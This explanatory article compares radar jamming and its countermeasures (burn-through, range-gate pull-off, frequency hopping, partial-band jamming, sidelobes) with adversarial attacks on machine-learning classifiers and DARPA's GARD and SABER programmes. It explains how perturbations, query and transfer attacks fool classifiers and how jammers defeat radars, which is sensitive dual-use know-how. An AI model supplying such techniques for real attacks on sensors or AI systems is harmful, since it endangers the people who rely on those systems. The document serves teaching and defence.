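# General hardening and threat-specific fixes in radar and machine learning

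## Two ways to defend a sensor against an opponent

Electronic warfare is the contest between forces that use radio waves, mostly for radar and communications, and opponents who try to stop them. An action that degrades an opponent's sensor, such as jamming a radar, is a countermeasure. A feature or tactic that keeps the sensor working anyway is a counter-countermeasure, also called electronic protection. A similar contest began in machine learning in the 2010s, when researchers found that slightly altering an image could make a well-trained model misclassify it. The study of how to resist such inputs is called adversarial robustness.

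Designers of radar and machine-learning systems can defend against an opponent in two broad ways. General hardening relies on limits that apply to a whole class of attackers, such as how much power they can transmit or the direction they must transmit from. A threat-specific fix relies on a known feature of one attack technique, so it usually can't be designed until someone has seen or guessed at the technique. One proposal treats certified robustness (a proof that no alteration of a stated kind changes a model's output) as the counterpart of general hardening, and adversarial training (training a model on attacked inputs) as the counterpart of threat-specific fixes. Whether the pairing holds depends on what each defence assumes about the attacker, and on what prevents the attacker from violating that assumption. In jamming, the laws of propagation prevent some violations.

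### The power budget of a jammed radar

A radar transmits a pulse of radio energy and receives any echo. The echo's delay *t* gives the target's range, *ct*/2, since the pulse travels out and back at the speed of light *c*. The antenna's direction gives the bearing, and the echo's change in frequency (the Doppler shift) gives the speed toward or away from the radar. The receiver always contains some noise, so the radar reports a target only where the received energy exceeds the noise by a large enough margin.

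The echo is faint because its energy spreads out twice. Suppose the radar transmits power $P_t$ through an antenna of gain $G_t$, the gain being the factor by which the antenna concentrates power in the direction it points. At range $R$ the energy has spread over a sphere of area $4\pi R^2$, so each square metre at the target receives $P_tG_t/4\pi R^2$. The target scatters some of this back. How much depends on its radar cross-section $\sigma$, an equivalent area in square metres. On the way home the scattered energy spreads over a second sphere of the same size, and an antenna with collecting area $A$ picks up

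$$S = \frac{P_t\,G_t\,\sigma\,A}{(4\pi R^2)^2}.$$

That is the fourth power of range. A jammer aboard the target, with power $P_j$ and antenna gain $G_j$, has only the return trip to make, so its signal spreads once:

$$J = \frac{P_j\,G_j\,A}{4\pi R^2}.$$

Dividing one by the other gives the jammer-to-signal ratio, which agrees with the formula in USAFA's *Jammer / J/S Explorer*, a teaching demonstration from the US Air Force Academy:

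$$\frac{J}{S} = \frac{P_j\,G_j}{P_t\,G_t}\cdot\frac{4\pi R^2}{\sigma}.$$

The jammer-to-signal ratio grows with the square of the range. Engineers usually quote it in decibels, where 10 dB is a factor of ten and 3 dB is roughly a factor of two, so halving the range lowers the ratio by 6 dB.

RF Cafe's *Jamming-to-Signal (J/S) Ratio*, a copy of part of a US Navy engineering handbook, works through an example. The radar transmits 10 kilowatts with a net antenna gain of 10,000. The aircraft is 31 kilometres away and has a cross-section of 9 square metres. The jammer transmits one watt and loses about two-thirds of it between its cable and its antenna. The jamming-to-signal ratio is 6.25 dB, which means the jamming reaches the radar about four times as strong as the echo.

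That may still not hide the aircraft. The burn-through range is the range inside which the radar can detect the target despite the jamming. If $K$ is the largest jammer-to-signal ratio at which the radar still detects its target, then

$$R_{bt} = \sqrt{\frac{K\,P_t\,G_t\,\sigma}{4\pi\,P_j\,G_j}}.$$

A modern radar that sorts echoes by Doppler shift can tolerate a jamming-to-signal ratio of roughly 10 dB, according to USAFA's course text *Electromagnetic Attack*. At that ratio, the radar in the Navy example already sees the aircraft at 31 kilometres. If the radar needed an echo as strong as the jamming, the aircraft could get within about 15 kilometres before burn-through. Burn-through range is inversely proportional to the square root of the jammer's power, so a jammer must quadruple its power to halve the range. Cutting the aircraft's cross-section to a quarter has the same effect, which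 is why stealth and jamming work well together.

A stand-off jammer flies on a separate aircraft, usually beyond the reach of the weapons that the radar directs. Now there are two ranges, $R_T$ to the target and $R_J$ to the jammer, and the radar's antenna has a different gain, $G_{RJ}$, in the jammer's direction:

$$\frac{J}{S} = \frac{4\pi\,P_j\,G_j\,G_{RJ}\,R_T^4}{P_t\,G_t^2\,\sigma\,R_J^2}.$$

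Here $G_t$ is the antenna gain for both transmitting and receiving along the main beam. A stand-off jammer often has to get in through the sidelobes, the directions outside the main beam in which an antenna retains some weak sensitivity. If the one-watt jammer in the Navy example were moved off the aircraft to five times the distance, and faced sidelobes a thousand times less sensitive than the main beam, it would need 25,000 times the power for the same ratio. USAFA tells students that, as the protected aircraft closes in, the ratio for a fixed stand-off jammer does not fall in the same way as it does for a jammer on the aircraft. It falls faster, because the jamming stays constant while the echo grows with the inverse fourth power of the target's range, so halving that range lowers the ratio by 12 dB.

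Both formulas count only the jamming power that lands inside the receiver's frequency band. A spot jammer concentrates its power in one narrow band and wastes it if the radar moves to another frequency. A barrage jammer covers the whole range of frequencies the radar might use, but if that range is ten times as wide as the receiver's band, only about a tenth of the power lands inside the band. A swept-spot jammer moves a narrow band of noise back and forth, and the radar may recover between sweeps.

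### Noise and false echoes

*Electronic Warfare Systems Test and Evaluation* (1981), George Masters's textbook for the US Naval Test Pilot School, divides transmitted countermeasures into two kinds. Noise jamming hides the target's echo in noise. Deception jamming leaves the real echo and adds false ones that mislead the radar about the target's range, speed or angle.

A noise jammer requires little information about the radar. The attacker needs its location and frequency, sometimes only approximately. A deception jammer needs much less power than a noise jammer, and the radar's operators may not notice that anything is wrong. But its false echoes must match the radar's frequency, pulse width, pulse rate and scanning pattern, and if the radar keeps changing these, the jammer has to match the changes.

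Digital radio-frequency memory has made it much easier to match a radar's pulses. The device samples an incoming pulse, stores the samples, and transmits altered copies under software control. USAFA's *Active Deception* explains that a radar pulls weak echoes out of the noise by correlating what it receives with the waveform it sent, a process called matched filtering. A faithful copy correlates with that waveform as well as a true echo does, so the radar's own processing amplifies it, unlike noise, which correlates poorly.

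Range-gate pull-off is the standard example. A tracking radar keeps a short window of delays, the range gate, centred on the strongest return inside it. The jammer first sends back a copy of the radar's pulse with almost no added delay, but stronger than the true echo, so the gate settles on the copy. Then it gradually increases the delay, and the gate follows. Each extra microsecond moves the apparent target 150 metres farther away. Once the gate is well clear of the aircraft, the jammer switches off, leaving no return in the gate for the radar to track.

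A repeater of this sort can also escape the burn-through calculation, at least for a while. The calculation assumes that the jammer transmits at constant power. Masters points out that a repeater's output is usually proportional to the radar signal it receives. If its electronics amplify by a factor $G_e$, and it receives and transmits through antennas of equal gain $G_j$, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{J}{S} = \frac{G_e\,G_j^2\,\lambda^2}{4\pi\,\sigma},$$

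where $\lambda$ is the wavelength. Neither the range nor the radar's power appears in it. Doubling the radar's power halves the ratio for a jammer that is already transmitting all it can, and does nothing at all against a repeater with amplification to spare. Only when the repeater reaches its maximum output, as it must at some point as the aircraft closes in, does the square law return.

Attackers also choose between general methods, such as noise jamming, and specific ones, such as deception. Masters describes how attackers moved from noise to deception as they became more skilled, then returned to noise as radar designers became more skilled too. He says they returned because noise jamming depends on so few details of the radar that changing those details does little to stop it.

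### Fooling a learned classifier

A learned classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the brightness values of an image, and outputs a label. Its builders run labelled examples through it and adjust the many numbers that determine its behaviour, called weights, until its outputs mostly match the labels. They then measure its accuracy on new examples of the same kind. Ordinary training and testing do not include inputs designed to make the classifier fail.

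An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model misread it. *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from the US military's research agency DARPA, cites an altered stop sign. A person could still read it easily, but a self-driving car's model took it for a 45 mph speed limit sign.

Many small changes to an input can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. A simple classifier multiplies each input value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds the results, and chooses a label according to whether the total is above or below zero. If an attacker may change each value by at most $\varepsilon$, the most effective attack raises or lowers every value by $\varepsilon$ according to the sign of its weight, which moves the total by $\varepsilon\sum|w_i|$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight has size 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ is 1/255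 of the brightness scale, which the eye can hardly detect, the total moves by about 5.9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.015.

A classifier can resist random noise well and still be fooled by an attacker, much as a radar's matched filter suppresses noise but passes a good copy of the radar's pulse. Modern networks are far more complicated than a weighted sum, but they often behave much like one when the input changes only slightly. An attacker who has the weights can use the same calculus that trains the model to compute which direction to push each input value. An attacker without them can send in trial inputs and watch the outputs, or develop the attack on a similar model and hope it also works on the target.

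A model's robustness is defined relative to a threat set, which is the set of alterations that a defender assumes an attacker may make. If $T(x)$ is the set of altered versions of an input $x$, a classifier $f$ is robust at $x$ when $f(x') = f(x)$ for every $x'$ in $T(x)$. A common threat set allows every pixel to change by at most $\varepsilon$. Another allows any change inside a small patch, which describes an attacker with a printed sticker. A defence built for the first may be ineffective against the second. The altered stop sign falls outside any threat set that allows only invisible changes. For a radar, a threat set might contain every waveform below a certain power that arrives from outside the main beam.

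Within the threat set, how well a defence works depends on how hard the attacker tries. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it. Testing a new defence only with older attacks shows how well it works against attackers who don't know about it. Radar designers have long had to expect better-informed opponents, because opposing forces record radar signals and use the recordings to design their jammers.

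### A scale from general to specific

In either field, a defence is general to the extent that it relies on limits that apply to every attacker in a broad class, and specific to the extent that it relies on features of one technique. Most real defences fall between the two, and a defence can become more general or more specific when something else in the system changes.

Leading-edge tracking, for example, counters range-gate pull-off by following the front edge of the return, because the true echo arrives before the jammer's copy. This looks like a fix for one trick, and it works only if the copy is late. A jammer cannot answer a pulse it has not yet received, but it can predict the next one. Masters notes that if the radar sends pulses at a steady interval, a jammer can time its copy to arrive ahead of the next true echo, and the radar then tracks the copy. If the radar varies the interval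 unpredictably, the jammer loses that option, and no repeater on the aircraft can avoid being late. The same tracking circuit then relies on a much firmer limit.

General defences also work against only some threats. More transmitter power helps against every constant-power noise jammer, whatever its waveform, but the repeater formula shows that it does not help against a family of repeater jammers. Masters adds that the extra power helps only if the jammer does not increase its own.

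A defense built for a particular threat set therefore depends heavily on what keeps the attacker within that set. Sometimes it is physics, as with the spreading of a signal over distance. Often it is cost and engineering, as when weight, cooling and electrical supply limit the size of the jammer an aircraft can carry. In other cases the attacker's own purposes set the limit, as when someone altering a photograph wants nobody to notice. A limit may also be just a number that researchers picked so that they could compare results. The $\varepsilon$ in a robustness benchmark is frequently such a number, and an attacker who paints a physical object has no reason to stay within it.

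### What Masters advised and what DARPA found

Writers in both fields have drawn this distinction. Masters tells designers to build in "maximum resistance to interfering signals in general", to respond rapidly to new jamming practices, and to anticipate future ones where they can. He asks for all three because electronic warfare moves quickly, and each side soon counters the other's new techniques.

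According to Masters, general resistance comes largely from good radar engineering. Jamming often resembles natural noise, so a radar designed to maximize its echo relative to noise will also resist a fair amount of jamming. Rapid response depends on reconnaissance, because an opponent's technique must be recorded before anyone can counter it. Where possible, Masters prefers protections that operators can modify in the field to those fixed in the hardware, and he says this advantage is often decisive. His catalogue of more than fifty counter-countermeasures includes both general measures, such as raising the transmitter's power, and specific ones, such as leading-edge tracking, and he does not rank the general above the specific.

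DARPA made the same distinction when it launched Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in February 2019. It said that existing machine-learning defences targeted specific, pre-defined attacks and failed in tests against attacks they were not designed for. GARD aimed to develop defences against broad categories of attack, a theory of why models are vulnerable, and better ways to test them. Hava Siegelmann, the programme's manager at the time, compared the defences it sought to the immune system, which identifies an attack, defeats it, and remembers it for next time. The comparison fits Masters's advice better than the programme's stated aim, because remembering past attacks amounts to collecting specific fixes.

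The programme's best-known products are tools for testing. DARPA's *GARD*, the programme's web page, lists four public releases:

- Armory, a testbed for running attacks against defences under repeatable conditions
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences that began outside the programme
- APRICOT, a dataset for studying physical patches that fool object detectors
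- a set of self-study materials from Google Research

DARPA presents none of these as the broad defence that it had set out to find. The self-study materials contain defences that represent common ideas and are known to be broken, so that researchers can practise finding out why. In announcing the releases, DARPA (2021) explained that they were needed because developers often believed that a defence would work across a range of attacks, and then found that it failed against minor deviations. Weak testing had let these developers mistake a specific defence for a general one.

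In 2025 DARPA began a follow-on programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), to find out how much these attacks matter outside the laboratory. It aims to build a red team, a group that plays the opponent, for military systems that use AI. Researchers have known since at least 2014 that they can manipulate a model if they control its input. But DARPA's programme page, *SABER*, states that nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, and that the risks to fielded systems remain largely unknown. When deciding what to assume about an attacker, builders of battlefield classifiers have very little like the decades of recorded jamming that radar engineers can draw on.

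DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a planned 24-month programme of repeated exercises against autonomous ground and air vehicles. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, argued in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model. An opponent can also attack the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the software that prepares the data. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), also from DARPA, accordingly counts tampering with the environment in which a model runs as a valid attack. These threats extend well beyond altered pixels, so a model that withstands every small change to its input could still fail if someone corrupted the feed.

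In February 2026, BAE Systems won a $3.9 million SABER contract to develop physical, cyber and electronic-warfare techniques alongside attacks on the models (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). In May, Kitware (2026), a software research company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract that covers physical attacks and field tests and runs into 2028. As of early December 2026, the public record of SABER consists of plans and contracts, with no exercise results showing which attacks work on a moving vehicle in the field.

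## Frequency agility and spread spectrum

A noise jammer does the most damage when its operators know which frequency the radar will use next, because they can put all its power there. Frequency agility prevents this by changing the radar's frequency often and unpredictably. Designers can use it without recording the jammer or knowing its waveform, because they rely on the jammer having limited power and needing time to react. Better electronics have greatly reduced that time.

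### Changing frequency between pulses

A. Farina's chapter on counter-countermeasures in Skolnik's *Radar Handbook* (1990) describes two versions of frequency agility. In pulse-to-pulse agility, the radar picks a centre frequency from a large set for each pulse and receives the echoes on that frequency. In batch-to-batch agility, it sends a group of pulses on one frequency before changing to another.

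Suppose a radar transmits on one of 50 channels, each 10 MHz wide, in a 500 MHz band. If it always used the same channel, a jammer could concentrate all its power there. If the radar instead picks a channel at random for each pulse, a jammer that stays on one channel affects only about one pulse in 50. To affect every pulse, the jammer must spread its power across all 50 channels, which reduces the jamming in the receiver by a factor of 50, or 17 dB.

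Against a jammer on the target, burn-through range grows with the square root of that factor, or about 7.1 times. In the Navy handbook's example, a radar that needed an echo as strong as the jamming could detect the aircraft at about 15 kilometres. With agility, the formula gives 107 kilometres. Against a stand-off jammer, the range grows only with the fourth root, or about 2.7 times, which raises it from about 22 kilometres to 58 in the stand-off version of the example. These figures leave out receiver noise, which may well hide a small aircraft at 107 kilometres even without jamming.

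The factor of 50 also depends on how much bandwidth the jammer covered before the radar started to hop. A jammer that already covered the whole 500 MHz, perhaps because its operators never learned the radar's frequency, loses nothing.

A serious drawback of pulse-to-pulse agility is that the radar can no longer use Doppler processing. A radar measures Doppler shift by comparing the phase of successive echoes, meaning their position within the wave's cycle. At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, a target that moves 7.5 millimetres closer between pulses shortens the round trip by half a wavelength and shifts the phase by half a cycle. But a 10 MHz change in frequency also shifts the phase, by an amount that depends on the target's range, and a 15-metre error in the range changes that amount by a full cycle. A pulse with a bandwidth of 10 MHz measures range only to about 15 metres, so the radar can't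 separate the phase shift caused by its own frequency change from the much smaller shift caused by the target's motion.

Radars that look for aircraft against the ground need Doppler to separate the two, so they have to use batches. Agility also weakens clutter maps, which protect against ground echoes by storing the average background in each direction and range over several scans. Skolnik's handbook rates clutter maps as much less effective on frequency-agile radars than on fixed-frequency radars.

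### How quickly a jammer can follow

When a radar changes frequency only between batches of pulses, a jammer may have time to find each new frequency and retune to it. Engineers call a jammer that does this a follower jammer. A radar that sends 1,000 pulses a second in batches of 16 stays on each frequency for 16 milliseconds. If the jammer takes one millisecond to retune, it can spoil about 15 of the 16 pulses with its full power. A fast enough follower jammer therefore removes most of the 17 dB gained from batch-to-batch agility.

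Jammers now need only tens of nanoseconds to detect a radar's carrier frequency, far less than the length of a typical pulse, according to Liu, Pu and colleagues (2026) in *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization*. A jammer that responds after 50 nanoseconds misses only 5% of a one-microsecond pulse. *Achieving Hiding and Smart Anti-Jamming Communication* (2025) reports the same trend for radio links, where switching frequency works well against jammers that track poorly but less well against newer ones that detect and track the signal.

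Distance limits a follower jammer more firmly than its electronics do. The jammer can't transmit on the new frequency until the pulse reaches it, so its noise gets back to the radar no sooner than an echo from its own position. A jammer on the target can therefore cover nearly all of the target's echo and hide whatever lies beyond it, but nearer ranges stay clear. A stand-off jammer is usually farther from the radar than the aircraft it protects. If the jammer is at 155 kilometres and the aircraft at 31, the jammer's response arrives about 830 microseconds after the aircraft's echo. If the radar hops on every pulse, following can't protect that aircraft, so the jammer has to spread its power across frequencies.

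A follower jammer also has to listen while it transmits, and its own noise can drown out the radar's next pulse. Masters describes two main remedies for this "look-through" problem. The jammer can isolate its receiving antenna from its transmitting one, or it can stop jamming at intervals to listen, which gives the radar some moments without jamming.

A repeater jammer copies the radar's pulse, so it matches the frequency without having to identify it, and frequency agility doesn't dilute its power. But it can transmit a copy only after the pulse arrives. With agility, transmitting before the next pulse arrives would require predicting that pulse's frequency as well as its timing. Without that prediction, the jammer can send only late copies, which leading-edge tracking can reject.

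### Spread spectrum and processing gain

Engineers developed a more general theory of this protection for radio links. A spread-spectrum transmitter uses a code, which the receiver also has, to spread its signal over far more bandwidth than the data needs. *The Spread Spectrum Concept* (Scholtz, 1977) describes the two best-known forms. A direct-sequence transmitter rapidly changes the phase of its signal, commonly a thousand or more times for each bit of data. A frequency-hopping transmitter uses the code to choose its next frequency.

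The receiver generates the same code, aligns it with the incoming signal, and uses it to undo the spreading. The wanted signal shrinks back to its original bandwidth. Interference that doesn't carry the code goes through the same operation and comes out spread across the wide band. A narrow filter then keeps the signal and removes most of the interference. If $B_{ss}$ is the spread bandwidth and $B_{bb}$ is the bandwidth of the filter, the receiver improves the ratio of signal to interference by the processing gain

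$$G_p = \frac{B_{ss}}{B_{bb}}.$$

Scholtz showed that, with an ideal code, the average interference power that remains after the receiver's processing is nearly the same whatever the shape of the interference's spectrum. By this measure, a jammer gains nothing by concentrating its power on one frequency, because the receiver spreads that power out. The result applies to a very broad class of attackers, provided that their interference is steady and independent of the code.

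Some of the processing gain goes to producing a usable signal. The remainder is the jamming margin, which is the largest ratio of jamming to signal at which the link still works. In decibels,

$$M_J = G_p - (S/N)_{\min} - L,$$

where $(S/N)_{\min}$ is the signal-to-noise ratio that the receiver needs after despreading and $L$ covers losses in the equipment. A link with 30 dB of processing gain that needs 10 dB and loses 2 dB has a margin of 18 dB, so it can tolerate jamming 63 times as strong as its signal.

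Similarly, many radars divide each long pulse into short sub-pulses with different phases, and a matched filter compresses the echo. The compression ratio equals the number of sub-pulses, so a pulse with 100 of them gains 20 dB over noise that doesn't match its phase code.

The code has to stay secret. Scholtz (1982), in *Origins of Spread-Spectrum Communications*, compares it to a cryptographic key and notes that every practical code repeats eventually because equipment has finite memory. He also writes that a jammer that can't predict the signal must use techniques independent of it. If the jammer learns the pattern, it can concentrate its power again. *Software Platform for Hybrid Pseudo-Random Sequence Generation and Predictability Analysis* (2026) warns that conventional hopping systems are vulnerable to this because they derive their sequences from linear-feedback shift registers, simple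 circuits that compute each new bit from earlier ones. A register with 20 stages can run for more than a million bits before it repeats, yet 40 consecutive bits are enough to reconstruct the whole sequence. Practical systems need a stronger generator or a truly random source.

The two ends of a radio link must agree on the code in advance, either by generating it from a shared key or by storing a copy at each end. A radar can usually avoid this because its transmitter and receiver sit side by side. It can draw each frequency from a random physical process and pass it directly to the receiver, so an opponent has no sequence to reconstruct.

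Repeaters are a bigger problem for a radar than for a communications link. A repeated signal carries the correct code, so it isn't independent interference. A link's receiver can still reject it, because the receiver has locked on to the direct signal and a good code correlates weakly with a delayed copy of itself. A radar can't accept only one particular delay, because it has to measure the delay.

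### Jamming only part of the band

Processing gain describes average interference power, but a link can fail even when the average looks harmless. One example is a link that uses frequency-hopped binary signalling. For each bit, the transmitter hops to a new part of the band and sends a tone on one of two neighbouring frequencies, one for 0 and the other for 1. The receiver picks the frequency with more energy. This is called noncoherent detection because it ignores the phase.

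Let $E_b$ be the energy the receiver collects for each bit, and let $N_J$ be the jamming power divided by the whole hopping bandwidth. Call their ratio $x = E_b/N_J$. If the jammer spreads noise evenly over the band, and other noise is negligible, the share of bits that the receiver gets wrong is

$$P_{\text{full}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-x/2}.$$

The link looks very safe because its error rate falls exponentially as $x$ increases. An error rate of one bit in 100,000 requires $x = 21.6$, or 13.4 dB, and a little more transmitter power reduces errors sharply.

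Now let the jammer put the same total power into a fraction $\rho$ of the band. A hop lands in the jammed part with probability $\rho$. The noise there is $1/\rho$ times as dense, so the ratio for that bit falls from $x$ to $\rho x$. Hops that land elsewhere get through without error. The average error rate is

$$P(\rho) = \frac{\rho}{2}\,e^{-\rho x/2}.$$

If $\rho$ is too large, the noise is too thin to cause many errors. If it is too small, the noise rarely hits anything. Setting the derivative to zero gives the jammer's best choice, $\rho = 2/x$, whenever $x$ is above 2. The error rate is then

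$$P_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{e\,x} \approx \frac{0.37}{x}.$$

The error rate now falls in inverse proportion to signal strength instead of exponentially. At 13.4 dB, where full-band noise spoiled one bit in 100,000, a jammer that covers about 9% of the band spoils one in 59. To get back to one in 100,000, the link needs $x$ to be about 36,800, or 45.7 dB, which is 32 dB more and takes about 1,700 times the transmitter power. In *FH/MFSK Performance in Multitone Jamming*, Levitt (1985) credits Houston with demonstrating this inverse relationship.

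The jammer is still within its power limit. The full-band calculation is wrong because it also assumes that the jammer spreads its power evenly, which the jammer doesn't have to do. Testing a hopping link only with full-band noise is much like testing a classifier only with attacks that ignore its defence.

The jammer can't always narrow its attack this far. At 45.7 dB, the best fraction of the band to jam is about 1/18,000, and many systems have fewer than 18,000 channels. If the band holds 1,000 channels and the jammer has to cover at least one, the link needs about 38.9 dB, which is still over 25 dB more than it needs against full-band jamming.

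A jammer can do better with pure tones than with noise. Levitt analysed a jammer that places one tone, slightly stronger than the signal, in each frequency pair it attacks. When the tone falls on the frequency the transmitter is not using for that bit, the receiver picks the wrong one. The error rate becomes $1/x$, and the jammer needs 4.3 dB less power than it would with partial-band noise. With sixteen possible tones instead of two, the advantage grows to 10.5 dB.

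Hopping the two frequencies separately leaves a tone jammer no neighbouring pairs to aim at, but it makes the link more complicated and removes very little of the threat. Levitt found that tones scattered at random over the band do nearly as much damage when error rates are low, and separate hopping doesn't stop those.

### Recovering the loss with coding

Partial-band jamming works because each bit depends on a single hop. Viterbi and Jacobs showed that a link can recover most of the loss by sending each bit several times on different hops, which engineers call diversity. Levitt describes it as a simple repetition code. A jammer that covers a tenth of the band hits one hop in ten, but if each bit is sent on five independently chosen hops, it hits all five only once in 100,000 times. If the receiver knows which hops were clean, one clean hop is enough to recover the bit.

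The jammer has to widen its noise to hit more of the copies, and in doing so it thins the noise out. The transmitter pays something as well, because it divides each bit's energy among $L$ copies. For a receiver that recognizes jammed hops and adds up the energies it receives, a standard upper bound on the error rate under the worst partial-band noise is

$$P \le \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{4L}{e\,x}\right)^{L}, \qquad x \ge 3L.$$

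Too few copies leave the link exposed, and too many leave each copy too weak. The best number is about $x/4$, which gives

$$P \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-x/4}.$$

With repetition, the error rate again falls exponentially as the signal energy per bit rises, with half the exponent it had under full-band noise. An error rate of one in 100,000 takes about 16.4 dB and 11 copies of each bit, so repetition recovers 29 of the 32 dB lost to partial-band jamming. Repetition also forces the jammer to cover three-quarters of the band for the best effect, which is close to the full-band noise that the designers first assumed.

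The copies of each bit have to travel on different hops. A fast-hopping transmitter changes frequency for every copy. A slower one sends many symbols on each hop, so if the copies of a bit were sent together, a jammer that hit that hop would spoil them all. To prevent this, the transmitter interleaves the symbols, shuffling them before sending so that the copies of each bit go out on widely separated hops, and the receiver puts them back in order. Interleaving adds delay because the receiver has to wait for the last copy.

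More elaborate codes do better than plain repetition. *Spread Spectrum Communications Handbook, Electronic Edition* puts typical coding gains against jamming at 30 to 60 dB for an error rate of one in 100,000, compared with 4 to 5 dB in ordinary noise. The gains are larger mostly because the uncoded link performs so badly under jamming. *Error-correcting codes against the worst-case partial-band jammer* compared a wide range of codes and found that the best results came from combining a larger set of tones with the optimum amount of diversity.

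All this assumes that the receiver can tell which hops were jammed. If it just adds up the energy from every copy, one heavily jammed hop can outweigh several clean ones. Levitt assumes that the receiver can always identify the jammed hops. In that analysis, the receiver treats a hop as jammed if it finds energy on more than one of the possible frequencies, since a clean signal occupies only one. Real receivers will sometimes get this wrong, and the jammer then regains some of the 29 dB.

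Frequency-agile radars have difficulty combining several pulses to find a faint target, because the jamming may be much stronger at some frequencies than at others. In Skolnik's handbook, G. V. Trunk recommends a ratio detector, which divides each pulse's return by the noise level at neighbouring ranges before adding the pulses together. A heavily jammed pulse then adds little to the total, and the radar can detect a target from a few clean pulses. But a short burst of interference at one range can produce a huge ratio and trigger a false alarm. Designers therefore limit how much any one pulse can contribute, which reduces sensitivity somewhat.

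The calculated optimum also depends on who chooses first. The usual analysis finds the worst jamming for each number of copies and then picks the number that limits the damage. *Strategies for FH/MFSK signaling with diversity in worst-case partial-band noise* shows that reversing the order gives a different answer, so there is no pair of choices that neither side would want to change. The usual order is safer for a designer because engineers normally settle the code when they build the equipment, while a jammer's operators can adjust its bandwidth during an engagement.

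### Learning to choose and learning to predict

A radar can also examine the jamming before it changes frequency. Skolnik's handbook describes automatic frequency selection, in which the radar finds gaps in the jamming spectrum and transmits where the jamming is weakest. This works well against spot noise and uneven barrages, but it makes the radar's next frequency easier to predict, since a jammer can look for the same gaps or leave one open on purpose. The same trade-off arises in recent work with learning algorithms.

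Liu and colleagues simulated a radar that divides each pulse into four sub-pulses and picks one of three frequencies for each sub-pulse. After each pulse, the radar identifies which frequencies the jammer used. The researchers counted how many pulses each learning method needed before the ratio of echo to interference stayed at 3 dB.

The easiest jammer concentrated on two of the three frequencies, with fixed probabilities. A method that modelled the jammer's behaviour needed 8 pulses, while a deep Q-network, a common reinforcement-learning method that builds no such model, needed about 40,000. A harder jammer looked at the last two pulses and usually attacked whichever frequency the radar had used most. Against it, the two methods needed 2,200 and 1.2 million pulses. At the simulated rate of 1,000 pulses a second, that is about two seconds against 20 minutes, and few engagements would give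 a radar 20 minutes to learn.

The faster method is fast because it assumes the jammer follows a fixed rule based on recent pulses, so it can quickly produce a threat-specific fix. Against the easiest jammer, the best policy is to use the third frequency every time, but a jammer that monitored the radar would soon detect the pattern. The tests didn't include a jammer that learns from the radar's behavior. They also didn't include a radar that picks its frequencies at random, which would lose a third of its sub-pulses on average to any jammer that has to commit to a frequency in advance.

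Choosing channels at random limits how often a jammer can succeed, a guarantee that learned choice lacks. If a jammer can attack one channel in 12 and the transmitter picks uniformly at random, the jammer hits one transmission in 12 on average, or 8.3%. Knowing how the transmitter chooses doesn't help the jammer unless it can also see each choice in time to react. Some defences for classifiers use randomness in the hope of similar protection.

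*Model-Adaptive and Risk-Constrained Frequency Hopping Against Predictive Jammers* (Chen and Zhou, 2026) simulated a 12-channel radio link to see how much of this protection a learning transmitter loses. Some channels carried data better than others at any moment, so the transmitter had a reason to favour them. In the hardest test, the jammer predicted which channels it would favour from past behaviour and from channel conditions that both sides could see.

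| How the transmitter chose its channel | Transmissions hit | Data delivered (Mbit/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing learning method | 17.2% | 3.24 |
| Learning that also weighs the risk of a hit | 13.4% | 3.24 |
| The same, with the expected hit rate capped at 11% | 10.8% | 3.10 |
| The same, capped at 8.5% | 8.5% | 2.66 |

When the jammer predicted channels, it hit the existing method about twice as often as it would have hit a random hopper. Weighing the risk prevented some of those hits with almost no loss of data, because the transmitter could often find a channel that was both good and hard to predict. Getting close to the random hopper's rate meant losing about 18% of the data. When the jammer attacked at random, it hit the learning transmitters no more often than it would have hit a random hopper.

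The cap on hits holds only under conditions that favour the defender. The jammer must commit to a channel before the transmitter chooses, so the cap does not cover a jammer fast enough to follow the transmitter's choice. The transmitter must also know how likely the jammer is to attack each channel. The simulation gives it these probabilities, but in the field it would have to estimate them. Chen and Zhou show that the hit rate can exceed the cap by up to the largest error in these estimates. With an 11% cap, an error of three percentage points could therefore allow a hit rate of 14%, which is worse than the uncapped method's rate.

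More bandwidth helped more than better learning did. When Chen and Zhou increased the number of channels from 8 to 32, the hit rate of the risk-weighing transmitter fell from 19.9% to 4.7%, and the data it delivered rose from 2.9 to 3.6 Mbit/s.

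## Sidelobe blanking, sidelobe cancellation and home-on-jam

A repeater jammer can copy a radar's frequency and code, but its signal still arrives from the jammer's location. Radar designers use this to reject signals that come in from the side, and missile designers use it to steer toward whatever is transmitting. Neither method requires knowing the jammer's waveform. Attackers usually respond by adding or moving jammers, and the war in Ukraine has made this contest unusually visible.

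### Where sidelobes come from

An antenna is directional because it adds up the waves that arrive across its whole width. Waves from straight ahead arrive in step and reinforce each other, while waves from the side reach one edge before the other, so they are out of step and mostly cancel. The cancellation is complete only at certain angles, and the sensitivity that remains between those angles forms the sidelobes. If a flat antenna weights every part of its surface equally, its strongest sidelobe is about 13 dB below the main beam, so a jammer in that sidelobe needs only about 20 times the power it would need in the main beam.

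Designers can lower the sidelobes by giving less weight to the antenna's edges. That widens the main beam, so keeping it narrow takes a larger, more expensive antenna. Farina reported in Skolnik's 1990 handbook that electronically steered antennas could readily achieve peak sidelobes 30 to 35 dB below the main beam. To reach 45 dB, engineers had to hold phase errors across the antenna to about 5 degrees, which they generally managed only in mechanically steered antennas.

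The stand-off jammer in the Navy example faced sidelobes 30 dB below the main beam. If the sidelobes were 45 dB below it, the jammer would need 32 times the power. Low sidelobes protect against any waveform and any number of jammers outside the main beam, so they are a more general defense than the blankers and cancellers that designers add.

### Blanking pulses from the side

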